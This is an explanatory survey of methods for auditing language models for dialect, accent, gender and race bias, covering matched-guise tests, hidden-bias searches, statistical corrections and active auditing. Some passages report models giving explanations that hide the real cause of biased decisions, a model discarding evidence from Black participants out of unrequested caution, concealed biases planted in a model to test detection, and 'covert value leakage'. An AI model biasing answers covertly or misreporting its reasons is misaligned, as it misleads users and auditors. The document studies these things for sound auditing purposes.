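In the 1960s, sociolinguists began playing recordings of the same words in two accents or languages and asking listeners what the speaker was like. Hofmann and colleagues adapted this matched-guise technique to language models. Their version works like other paired tests, but changes the dialect.

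1. The tester collects pairs of texts that mean the same thing in two dialects. Hofmann's team used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".
2. The tester puts each text into an unfinished sentence about its author, such as: A person who says this tends to be...
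3. The model receives each sentence separately, and the tester records the probability it gives to various next words, such as "intelligent" or "lazy".
4. The tester compares those probabilities across all the pairs, and repeats the test with other wordings of the sentence.

Let $a_i$ be the sentence containing the $i$-th text in African American English and $s_i$ the sentence containing its translation. Over $n$ pairs, the association of a word $x$ with the dialect is

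$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(x \mid a_i)}{p(x \mid s_i)}.$$

If the model assigns "lazy" a probability of 0.4 percent after the dialect version and 0.2 percent after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means the dialect makes the word more likely. The formula requires token probabilities, so when a provider returns only text, testers ask the model for ratings or choices instead.

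Hofmann and colleagues ran the test on twelve versions of five models. When they asked GPT-4 openly about African Americans, its five strongest associations included "intelligent" and "brilliant". For people who wrote in African American English, the five strongest were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models also tended to match the dialect with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard American English with psychologist, professor and economist.

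The researchers then described imaginary trials in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. The models chose conviction in 68.7 percent of cases with African American English and 62.1 percent of cases with Standard American English. When the prompt specified first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence in 27.7 and 22.8 percent of cases, respectively. These figures are evidence that dialect affects the models' decisions, but they do not show how large the effect would be in a realistic task, since a court would not decide a case on a tweet alone. Ten of the twelve versions were also early models (GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5) trained without human feedback.

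The team compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it, to see what the feedback changes. They scored each model's top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The score for African Americans as a named group rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The score for writers of the dialect barely moved, from −1.15 to −1.03, and the difference could be due to chance. A developer who checked only the first score could wrongly conclude that human feedback had removed the bias.

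### Later tests of dialect

The effect has persisted in newer models. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs with Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, asking for ratings from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They measured each gap in ratings by its effect size, the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

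When the models rated each tweet alone, the standard version did better on nearly every trait. Effect sizes were between 0.59 and 0.69 for being articulate, but below 0.2 for determination. When the models rated both versions together, most gaps widened, and DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes grew by about half on average. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show this increase. The side-by-side results matter for hiring because a model that ranks candidates compares them with each other.

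The models rated the tweets, not the people who wrote them. The largest gaps were in ratings of how articulate, incoherent and unsophisticated the tweets were, which partly depend on the form of a text. A model could rate a tweet as unsophisticated because it is informal, without being prejudiced against its author, so these ratings are weaker evidence of prejudice than a choice of job or verdict.

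*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) used 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in seven regional dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, to avoid the informality of tweets. GPT-4o produced standard German versions, which a native speaker checked and corrected. All ten models tested, including GPT-5 Mini, associated the dialect writers with negative traits such as being uneducated. The models also made decisions that fitted the stereotypes. For instance, Llama-3.1 70B consistently gave the dialect writer the job that needed less education.

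Models are not always careful when a group is named. Bui's team found more bias when they told the model that someone wrote in a dialect than when they showed it the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues found the same with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini when tweets were shown side by side, but labels did not increase the bias of DeepSeek-V3 or Llama when each tweet was shown alone. *Aligning to What?* (2025), another matched-guise study of models trained with human feedback, found that all of them also had negative associations with African Americans when the group was named. One reason dialect labels can increase bias may be that developers have trained models to be cautious about race but have paid less attention to dialect names.

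### What a dialect carries besides race

The main objection to these tests is that a dialect, like a name, can suggest several things at once. African American English may suggest a speaker's race, class or region, or the formality of the occasion. It may also be harder for a model to understand. A matched-guise test can show that changing the dialect changes the output, but not which of these factors caused the change.

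Hofmann and his co-authors checked whether a general bias against dialects or against departures from standard English could explain their results, and concluded that neither explanation was adequate. They also tested individual features of African American English, such as the habitual "be" and the word "finna" (about to). Each feature produced stereotyped associations by itself, and texts with more of these features produced stronger ones.

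Another control is to add dialects that separate race from prestige. Dalhousie University's *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study in which Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji wrote 260 sets of sentences with the same meaning in standard English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They had ten open-weight models judge the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, and the models associated the varieties with different stereotypes. Nigerian Standard English is useful here because it is prestigious and its speakers are mostly Black. If a model marks down Pidgin but not Nigerian Standard English, prestige is the more likely cause. If it marks down both, race is a possible cause, but so is nationality.

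Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence for the objection in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They used 14.8 million prompts to ask Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 for advice on medical symptoms, salaries and employment law. Each question had the same right answer whatever the user's race or sex. They signalled race in four ways: a first name, a dialect, a record of the user's earlier conversations, or an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male".

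For each question, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without any cue. The type of cue affected these shifts more than the race it was supposed to signal. The shifts for Black and White users with the same type of cue had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.66 for users of the same race with different types of cue. This suggests that models don't have one settled way of treating Black users, because if they did, all four cues for a Black user should have moved the answers similarly.

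The direction of bias also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues showed racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. A tester who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about a third of the time, though the majority is not necessarily right. Some of these disagreements may matter little in practice, because the gaps for names and past conversations were mostly close to zero, and with so many prompts even a tiny gap has a narrow confidence interval.

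Tonneau and colleagues then asked the models to guess each user's race. From dialect alone, GPT-5.2 guessed that the user was Black only 9.7 percent of the time, and OLMo2 never did. Yet dialect changed OLMo2's answers more than any other model's. This suggests that dialect can affect a model's output without the model identifying the speaker as Black. But the evidence is indirect, because a model's stated guess may not reflect everything that influences it. In all nine combinations, the answers were also related to how hard the text was to read, as measured by word and sentence length.

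The researchers recommend using several realistic cues, reporting the result for each, and checking what else each cue changes in the text. To check for readability, for example, a tester could add a third version of each text, in standard English that is as informal and easy to read as the dialect version. If the model treats that version like the dialect version, the dialect's association with race is probably not the cause of the difference in treatment.

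### Accents and clarity of speech

Models that accept spoken input also receive the speaker's accent. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the advice that three speech models gave to speakers with different accents. In direct comparisons of helpfulness, replies to speakers with an Eastern European accent won only 31.6 percent of the time and lost to those for every other accent. But 88 percent of the comparisons for respectfulness were ties, so a tester who checked only for rudeness would have found almost no difference.

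To check whether the result depended on the particular speakers or on what they said, *VIBE* (2026) repeated its accent test on a second collection of recordings, from 24 speakers with a different set of first languages. These speakers read many different sentences, whereas everyone in the first collection had read the same paragraph. Models that were more sensitive to accent in one collection tended to be more sensitive in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The effect also varied by task. On the second collection, the paper's index of how much accent changed the answers averaged 8.25 for giving advice and 1.97 for reviewing job candidates.

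Not every study finds a large effect. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) evaluated nine models and found them relatively robust to demographic differences between speakers, but much more sensitive to the language and the order of the answer options. This does not contradict the other findings, because the study measured accuracy and consistency on questions with fixed options. A model might choose the right option for every speaker and still give some of them less helpful advice.

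When a model treats speakers with different accents differently, it may have misheard some of them. Repeating the test with new speakers does not rule this out, because the model may have trouble with the same accents again. A tester can ask the model to transcribe each recording and exclude those it gets wrong. Kim, Yoo and colleagues, in *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, used a stricter control for models that accept both sound and images. They paired the same recording of a native speaker with pictures of different people and asked the model to rate the speaker's proficiency. Since the audio is identical, any difference in the ratings must come from the picture. Their results differed between English and Korean. But this control tests the effect of appearance instead of accent, so it cannot show how much of an accent gap is due to mishearing.

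### Taking an application apart

Résumés contain several cues at once. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (*Before a Human Reads the Name*, 2026) took 2,484 anonymised résumés and wrote twelve versions of each, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They kept work history, education and skills the same, but changed the name, title, pronouns, memberships, languages and a few descriptive phrases, using words like "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. They then gave the résumés to five models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek and Llama, in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert.

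Every model in both roles estimated a higher average salary for the male versions, by between 1.0 and 2.8 percent. GPT-4o-mini, as an ordinary recruiter, gave them $899 more on average. The male and female versions differed in their descriptive phrases as well as their names, so either could explain the gap. To separate the two, the researchers varied each cue independently in 300 résumés and tested four of the models.

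| What changed from female to male | Ordinary recruiter | Senior expert |
|---|---|---|
| Name, title and pronouns | Higher salary in 3 of 4 models | Higher salary in 1 of 4 models |
| Descriptive phrases | Higher salary in 4 of 4 models | Higher salary in 4 of 4 models |

Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the phrases accounted for the rest. An employer might regard an applicant's use of "decisive" as relevant, but a model that responds to it will disadvantage women if they tend to describe themselves in other terms.

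This is the opposite of what most recent interview tests found, in which models favoured women. The task may explain some of the difference, because women earn less than men on average and a model that tries to predict a salary could reproduce that gap even if it would invite more women to interview. Keita and colleagues found that differences between racial groups were less consistent across models. These differences are also harder to interpret, because the clause about memberships and languages varied between groups and some of its content could be relevant to a job.

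Like Gaebler and colleagues, the researchers checked whether models recognised the intended groups. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions in at least 98.5 percent of answers. The models identified the Native American versions in 48 percent of answers and the White versions in 8 percent. When they failed, they mostly answered that they could not tell.

### Word associations and decisions

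The word-association test uses the second way of getting around a model's caution. It may name a group openly, but the model only has to sort words. Xuechunzi Bai and three colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), and published the work in *PNAS* in 2025. They based it on the Implicit Association Test for humans, which measures how quickly people pair a group with good or bad words.

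A language model's speed would not be informative, so the test counts its choices. The tester gives it a shuffled list of words, half about careers and half about family, and tells it to write either "Ben" or "Julia" after each one. Let $c_B$ and $f_B$ be the numbers of career and family words that it gives to Ben, and $c_J$ and $f_J$ the numbers that it gives to Julia. The score is

$$\frac{c_B}{c_B+f_B} + \frac{f_J}{c_J+f_J} - 1.$$

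The score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is a complete match with the stereotype and 0 means no systematic association. Suppose there are eight career words and eight family words. If the model gives Ben seven career words and two family words, and gives Julia one career word and six family words, the score is 7/9 + 6/7 − 1, or about 0.63. The formula is undefined if the model gives every word to the same person, because one denominator is then zero. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that avoids this by adding the share of career words given to Ben to the share of family words given to Julia, then subtracting 1.

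Bai and colleagues found such associations in models that showed no bias on existing benchmarks. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports a similar contrast in seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3. None showed bias when asked directly, but in the association test, in both English and Spanish, they mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender" (not transgender).

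A model can score high without having a strong prejudice. It has to choose one name for every word, so even a slight leaning can produce the same choice each time. The mixed list also looks like a sorting exercise, which encourages the model to put all the career words together. The choices may also differ from what the model would say on reflection. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes ChatGPT pointing out the bias in its own associations when questioned about them.

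Bai's team therefore added a decision test, in which the model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns them to different roles. Bui and colleagues adapted this for German. For example, they asked the model which of two writers should visit a careers stall for psychiatrists and which should visit one for farmworkers. They scored each stereotypical choice as 1 and each choice that went against the stereotype as −1, then took the average. A score of 0.5 means that 75% of decisions were stereotypical.

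A model's associations often match its decisions, but one doesn't always predict the other. People in Germany tend to see dialect speakers as friendly. The models in Bui and colleagues' study linked dialect speakers with unfriendliness in the association test, but followed the human stereotype in the decision test. Both tests also require the model to give one person the less attractive role. A recruiter can invite both applicants, so a tester still needs to try the actual decision before drawing conclusions about hiring.

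### When caution itself causes a gap

A model's caution can also disadvantage the group it is meant to protect. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) tested this with a guessing game. The model must work out whether a coloured chip came from a mostly red urn or a mostly blue one. It sees one chip, and another participant reports the colour of a second. The model then rates that participant's reliability from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the report carries no information and the model in effect ignores it. The researchers changed only the description of the participant, for example from "a Black male professor" to "a white male professor". The reports were true 80 percent of the time, but the researchers did not tell the model this.

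The widest gap was in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with high reasoning effort. It discarded reports from Black participants 46 percent of the time and those from White participants 9 percent of the time, often saying that it would not take race into account. When it did assess a report, it gave Black participants slightly more credit, 0.85 against 0.81. If $\pi$ is the share of reports discarded and $d$ is the average reliability in the rest, the overall reliability is

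$$(1-\pi)\,d + \frac{\pi}{2},$$

which is 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for White ones. A tester who dropped the discarded cases as neutral answers would conclude that the model favoured Black participants. Even the overall average can hide the problem. Luna discarded 27 percent of the Black male professor's reports and 10 percent of the White one's, but gave both an average reliability of 0.77.

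The bias against Black participants is not a general property of current models. GPT-5.6 Terra discarded more reports from White participants than from Black participants (47 versus 35 percent at low effort), and Claude Opus 5 discarded none but trusted Black participants slightly more.

The models seemed to treat particular words, rather than the groups they describe, as sensitive. When Luna discarded a report from a "Black" participant, it cited identity 65 percent of the time. In Spanish, the models never cited identity when discarding reports from a "negro" participant, the ordinary translation, but cited it 70 percent of the time for "afrodescendiente". These figures come from the models' own explanations, which may not give the real cause. For example, Luna discarded 67 percent of reports from an "Indigenous" participant but cited identity in only 3 percent of its explanations. A tester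 should therefore use several words for each group and compare the model's decisions as well as its explanations.

Telling the model to be fair did not help. When Arnold and colleagues told Luna to treat the description as irrelevant, it discarded between 63 and 93 percent of reports from every group, including participants with no description. A warning that reports are sometimes inaccurate raised the share it discarded from 34 to 72 percent for Black participants and from 13 to 37 percent for White ones. The gap closed only when the researchers ran the game for twelve rounds, scored the model's estimates, and showed it after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the racial gap in trust was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations tested this way.

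## Searching for biases that nobody listed in advance

A paired test covers only the details that its designer thought to change. An employer who tests a screening model for race and sex bias will not learn that it also scores Spanish speakers higher. Wider searches cover attributes that nobody listed, or unlisted combinations of familiar ones. They involve many more comparisons, so the queries cost more and some results will look significant by chance.

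### Letting a model propose the attributes

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for unverbalized bias. The procedure needs only black-box access and a set of realistic inputs, such as job applications.

1. **Cluster the inputs.** Software groups applications with similar content. The researchers used ten clusters and took three examples from each.
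2. **Propose attributes.** A language model (OpenAI's o3) reads the 30 examples and lists attributes that might sway a biased person. It does not see the tested model's answers.
3. **Write paired variants.** Another language model rewrites each application twice, strengthening the attribute in one version and removing or reversing it in the other. A third model rates a sample of the pairs, and the attribute is dropped unless at least 75 percent of them change nothing else of importance.
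4. **Drop attributes that the tested model cites.** If its chain of thought gives the attribute as a reason in more than 30 percent of cases, the attribute is not hidden. The researchers check this on the original applications and again on the discordant pairs.
5. **Test the rest.** McNemar's test shows whether the discordant pairs favour one version, with a correction for the number of attributes.
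6. **Stop early or add more applications.** Testing starts with 200 applications and continues in larger batches until the result is clear, a clear result becomes very unlikely, or the applications run out.

The rating in step 3 removed 235 of the 556 proposed attributes, including résumé length. The shortened résumés had lost accomplishments as well as words, so a model might have preferred the longer ones for their extra information.

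### Correcting for many tests and repeated looks

If a tester tries 100 attributes that have no effect, about five will still pass the usual threshold of 0.05. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994.$$

The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each attribute to 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most 5 percent, whether or not the tests are independent.

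This makes real effects harder to detect. In the earlier formula for the number of pairs a test needs, the constant 7.84 rises to about 18.7, so the tester needs 2.4 times as many pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that with 1,600 pairs, a fifth of them discordant, the smallest gap they could reliably detect rises from 3.1 to 4.8 percentage points.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, instead of the chance of any false alarm at all. The tester calculates a p-value for each attribute, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the attribute had no effect. With the p-values in order from smallest to largest, the $k$-th of $m$ has the threshold

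$$\frac{0.05\,k}{m}.$$

For 100 attributes, the smallest p-value must be below 0.0005, the second smallest below 0.0010 and the tenth smallest below 0.0050. The tester finds the largest p-value that is below its threshold, and reports that attribute and every attribute with a smaller p-value. *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing models that predict medical risk, uses this procedure. The procedure suits a search whose findings will be tested again, while Bonferroni is safer when one false accusation would do serious harm.

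Early stopping creates a similar problem. A tester who checks the results after every batch, and stops as soon as they look significant, gets several chances at a false alarm. Arcuschin's team used the O'Brien-Fleming rule from clinical trials, which sets a much stricter threshold at the start. If $t$ is the fraction of the applications used so far, the threshold is

$$\alpha_t = 2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right],$$

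where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$, and $z$ is chosen to give the intended threshold when $t = 1$. For a final threshold of 0.0005, $z$ is about 3.48. Halfway through, $z/\sqrt{t}$ is 4.92 and the threshold is just under one in a million, so only overwhelming evidence ends the test early.

The researchers also stopped testing an attribute when simulations put its chance of reaching significance below 1 percent. Early stopping cut the total cost by about a third. The study cost roughly $5,000 in fees to model providers, or $97 for each effect found.

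### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on hiring, loan approval and university admissions. They found 52 hidden effects, which ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. Every gender effect favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured minorities.

Some of the 52 effects overlap, because the search often tested the same bias in several ways. In hiring, it tested gender bias in six ways, some of which changed first names and others pronouns. The hiring effects are in the same direction as those found by Karvonen and Marks, whose résumés the team reused, but are smaller. The models in the new study reasoned before deciding, and in the earlier study such reasoning had reduced the gaps.

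For about a third of the effects, the reported 95 percent confidence interval includes zero, which seems to conflict with their passing such a strict test. This is probably because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method for two separate groups, which makes them too wide for paired data.

The search also found effects that a standard test for race and sex would have missed.

| Attribute favoured | Task | Effect in percentage points |
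|---|---|---|
| Fluent Spanish | Hiring | QwQ-32B: 4.0 |
| Good English | Loans | Gemma 3 27B: 4.8; Gemma 3 12B: 3.5; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 2.1 |
| Formal tone | Loans | Gemma 3 27B: 4.4; Gemma 3 12B: 3.3 |

In one example, an applicant with a good credit score requested a $73,937 loan for a holiday. Gemma 3 27B refused the casually worded application, calling the loan's purpose "a significant red flag", but approved the formally worded version and rated the risk as very low.

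The Spanish effect could be a preference for people who speak several languages, or for an ethnic group. To test this, the researchers added fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 résumés and ran them through four models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had little effect. Mandarin raised it by 5.5 points in one model and by 2.5 or less in the others. This pattern suggests a preference for an ethnic group, but none of these results was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and QwQ-32B, which showed the original effect, was not among the four models.

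A search for hidden effects can leave out larger ones that the model mentions openly. In one model, good English raised acceptance in hiring by 21.5 points, but the procedure excluded it because the model cited it in 79 percent of the relevant responses. Grok 4.1 Fast had no hidden biases in admissions, largely because its reasoning mentioned so many attributes that the first check removed 87 percent of them. In one case it inferred from an applicant's name that she probably belonged to a minority, and wrote that this "adds diversity value". A tester who wants to know everything that affects a model's decisions should also test the attributes that this procedure discards.

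### How much the search can miss

To check the procedure, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B. They instructed the model to approve or reject loans based on each of 20 attributes, in both directions. They told it to conceal the rule in half the tests and state it in the other half. The procedure found 34 of the 40 concealed biases (85 percent), always with the right direction, and correctly excluded all 40 stated ones. It missed the other six because the model that checks for cited reasons wrongly classified related words in ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the bias.

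This is a better test of the check on cited reasons than of the whole search. The model was secretly instructed to "always" approve or reject, a much stronger bias than a gap of three points. The researchers also chose attributes that the procedure had already proposed, so the 85 percent does not measure the procedure's ability to find new ones.

An attribute that no model proposes will never be tested unless a person adds it to the list. Five repeated searches of the loan data with Gemma 3 12B found a gender effect every time, effects of good English and formal tone four times, and an ethnicity effect only twice. No run contradicted another, but a single run can miss an effect.

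Researchers can also get suggestions from the tested model's outputs. *RewardExplainer* (2026) does this for a reward model, which scores other models' answers during training. From 50 pairs of scored answers, it identified six suspicious preferences, including ones for redundant detail and prestigious-sounding language. For *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), researchers read models' responses and sorted the biases they saw into categories. One was the assumption that Asian or Hispanic users are not native English speakers.

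Arcuschin's team describes another limitation, which is that some variants may be confounded, meaning that they differ in more than the attribute being tested. The model that rated the pairs was within one point of a human rater, on a five-point scale, in only 80 percent of cases, so some flawed pairs probably went undetected. The apparent direction of an effect may also depend on the inputs. All the hiring tests concerned one software engineering job, and a preference for women there might not extend to nursing. Finally, some of the attributes may be legitimate reasons that a model failed to mention.

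### Searching combinations of traits

A bias can affect people with a particular combination of traits without showing up in the averages for either trait. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) describes a company whose hiring looks fair when sex and race are checked separately but discriminates against White men and Black women. The table gives invented figures for such a company, with 100 applicants in each of the four groups.

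| Applicants hired | White | Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 | 50 | 80 of 200 |
| Women | 50 | 30 | 80 of 200 |
| Total | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 160 of 400 |

Each sex and each race has a selection rate of 40 percent. Yet Black women succeed only 0.6 times as often as Black men.

With $n$ yes-or-no traits there are $2^n$ combinations, so ten traits produce 1,024 groups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) estimates that audits in Europe may have to cover several thousand groups.

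Each group also has fewer people. If selection rates are near 50 percent, a comparison of two groups of 5,000 can reliably detect a gap of 2.8 percentage points. With 50 people in each group, the smallest reliably detectable gap is 28 points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, uses the term "no-power zone" for cases where a group is too small for the data to reveal unfairness. *KAISEN* flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them.

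Computing time is a further obstacle. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* explains that searching all groups defined by simple combinations of features is generally as hard as a learning problem long regarded as intractable. Practical tools use shortcuts. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) describes an early tool, from 2020, that kept dividing a dataset until it found a group for which the model's errors were unusually large. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) presents a later tool that can search over a continuous variable such as age without first cutting it into bands, which earlier tools such as SliceFinder and SliceLine could not do directly.

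The tool *humancompatible.detect* (2025) looks for the combination of traits whose share differs most between two sets of people, such as accepted and rejected applicants. The sample it needs grows in proportion to the number of protected traits, rather than exponentially. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searches medical images for unlabeled groups on which a model performs badly, then uses the accompanying records to identify what their members have in common.

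### When two biases only add up

A person with two disadvantaged traits may fare worse than someone with either trait alone simply because the two effects add together. An interaction is a departure from that sum. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, show how easily a search can confuse the two. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety than the reference group and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the effects only add, a Muslim woman's ratings lie at a distance of

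$$\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$$

from the reference. Many audits would report an interaction because 5 is more than either 3 or 4, although the traits do not interact.

The team built 150 artificial datasets with no interactions and searched 738 pairs of traits in each. The usual rule, combined with a common significance test, wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset, while the team's own method flagged an average of 0.09.

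Their method predicts each person's ratings by adding up the separate effects of all the traits, then measures the gap between a group's average ratings and the prediction. To find how large this gap could be by chance, the researchers randomly reverse the sign of each person's prediction error and repeat the analysis 2,000 times. This preserves the separate effects but removes any interaction between traits. They record the largest standardised gap in each repetition, and flag a group only if its gap in the real data exceeds 95 percent of those maximums. Like Bonferroni, this limits the chance of any false alarm, but it also accounts for overlap between the tests.

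The researchers' method found 84 percent of the interactions they had planted, while the usual rule found 32 percent, even after they replaced its faulty significance test.

They then had 13 open models rate 10,000 invented Indian people on traits such as anxiety and agreeableness. Of the 738 pairs, their method flagged an average of 22 and the usual rule flagged 52, with about nine flagged by both. The combination of gender identity and sexual orientation produced the most flags in every model. Some of the 22 may be false alarms, because models answer in whole numbers and rounding can create small interactions. On rounded artificial data, the method raised at least one false alarm in 20 percent of datasets instead of the intended 5 percent.

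The search missed an interaction between caste and social class because too few of the invented people had each combination. When the researchers changed those two traits directly in matched descriptions, they found the interaction in 12 of the 13 models. A tester who can query a model can always create more examples of a rare group this way, which is impossible with a fixed set of records.

A test for interactions can also miss cases where a group is treated worse. The Muslim woman in the example has higher ratings for both anxiety and depression, even though the two effects add without interacting.

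### Choosing the most informative queries

An auditor who queries a model at random needs about four times as many queries to halve the error, according to a bound cited in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024). *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) began the theoretical study of an approach that needs fewer queries, in which the auditor uses the answers so far to choose the next query.

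Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, adapted this idea to language models. Their method, Bounded Active Fairness Auditing, measures how well a model ranks cases in each of two groups. For a model that detects abusive comments, the AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen abusive comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. The fairness gap for a model $h$ is

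$$\Delta(h) = \mathrm{AUC}_0(h) - \mathrm{AUC}_1(h),$$

where 0 and 1 are the two groups. If the AUC is 0.90 for comments about one group and 0.76 for comments about the other, the gap is 0.14.

The auditor needs a large pool of texts with known groups and correct labels, and chooses an acceptable error $\varepsilon$.

1. Query the model on a small sample that covers both groups and both labels.
2. Train two small stand-in models whose scores must match the audited model's scores on every text queried so far, within a set tolerance. Train one of them, $h_{\max}$, to make the gap as large as possible, and the other, $h_{\min}$, to make it as small as possible.
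3. Calculate the gap for each stand-in. If half the distance between $\Delta(h_{\max})$ and $\Delta(h_{\min})$ is at most $\varepsilon$, stop and report the midpoint.
4. Otherwise, calculate $|h_{\max}(x) - h_{\min}(x)|$ for every text $x$ that remains in the pool.
5. Query the audited model on the texts where this difference is largest, then return to step 2.

For example, the stand-ins might have gaps of 0.05 and 0.17 after the first round, which gives an estimate of 0.11 ± 0.06. Each further answer rules out some of the models that fitted the earlier answers. Once the gaps are 0.12 and 0.16, the estimate is 0.14 ± 0.02. Texts on which the stand-ins agree would barely narrow the range, so the auditor does not use queries on them.

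Hartmann's team tried the method on a comment classifier with a planted gap of about 0.14, and on GPT-4.1-mini, which had to infer people's occupations from short biographies. The table compares the method with random sampling that keeps the groups in fixed proportions.

| Audit | Acceptable error | Queries, active method | Queries, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
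| Abusive comments | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Occupations | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Occupations | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest reduction in queries is 41-fold, but random sampling varied so much between runs that the 95 percent interval for its query count runs from 1,268 to 7,652. At the lower end, the reduction would be about ninefold. In the occupation audit, the true gap between men and women was only 0.02 to 0.045. An auditor who reported no gap would have met the looser target of 0.05, so the stricter target is more informative.

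The researchers counted queries until the average error, measured against a known answer, fell below the target. A real auditor doesn't know the answer and must rely on the range between the two stand-ins. In the comment audit, that range contained the true gap about 95 percent of the time. It did so less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which is much larger than the stand-ins and built differently, so Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the range as a guarantee in such cases. The method reduces the number of queries but requires repeated training, which takes more computing.

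Although the auditor still has to specify the groups, a cheaper audit makes it possible to check more of them. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, go further by auditing several groups at once. If $m_i$ is the model's average output for group $i$, they estimate

$$\mu = \max_{i,j}\,(m_i - m_j),$$

the widest gap between any two groups. Their method learns how the model's outputs compare between groups, and identifies the kinds of input for which the gap is largest. It does not reconstruct the model, which might worry an owner who fears that an auditor could copy it.

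Ajarra and Basu also consider an owner who alters some answers once the auditor's estimate begins to show a gap. A modified version of their method can still estimate the gap if the chance that the owner corrupts any one comparison stays below one half, but it needs more queries.

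## Measuring slant in open-ended answers

People also ask language models for estimates, advice and essays, which contain no yes or no to count and often have no agreed right answer. Nobody knows the true probability that technology shares will crash, so a tester cannot call an answer of 45 percent wrong. But suppose the question is about the whole market, and the model estimates 45 percent for users planning to invest in one company and 50 percent for those investing in its rival. Something other than the evidence has changed the answer.

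### Turning answers into distributions

Tests of open-ended answers extend the paired test in four steps.

1. **Write matched prompts.** They differ in one detail, as in other paired tests, or ask for the opposite sides of one argument.
2. **Sample repeatedly.** The tester sends each prompt many times.
3. **Score each answer.** If the answer is a number, a simple rule can extract it. For longer text, testers often use a judge model, which is a language model that scores answers according to written instructions (a rubric).
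4. **Compare the distributions.** The tester looks at the full spread of scores for each prompt, as well as the average.

*Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) points out that a biased association may appear only in a model's less likely outputs. The paper's tool replaces a word in a prompt such as "She decided to work as" with names from a list, then merges hundreds of continuations into a tree that shows how often each occurs.

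Averages can also hide differences between groups. Suppose a judge rates advice from 1 to 10, and the advice to one group of users always gets a 5, while the advice to another gets a 9 half the time and a 1 otherwise. Both groups average 5, but half of the advice to the second group was useless.

### Estimates that favour a good cause

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own preferences affect the information it gives. They define value leakage as a model's values shifting its answer against the user's wishes. They call the leakage covert if someone who took the model's statements at face value would think the answer was unbiased.

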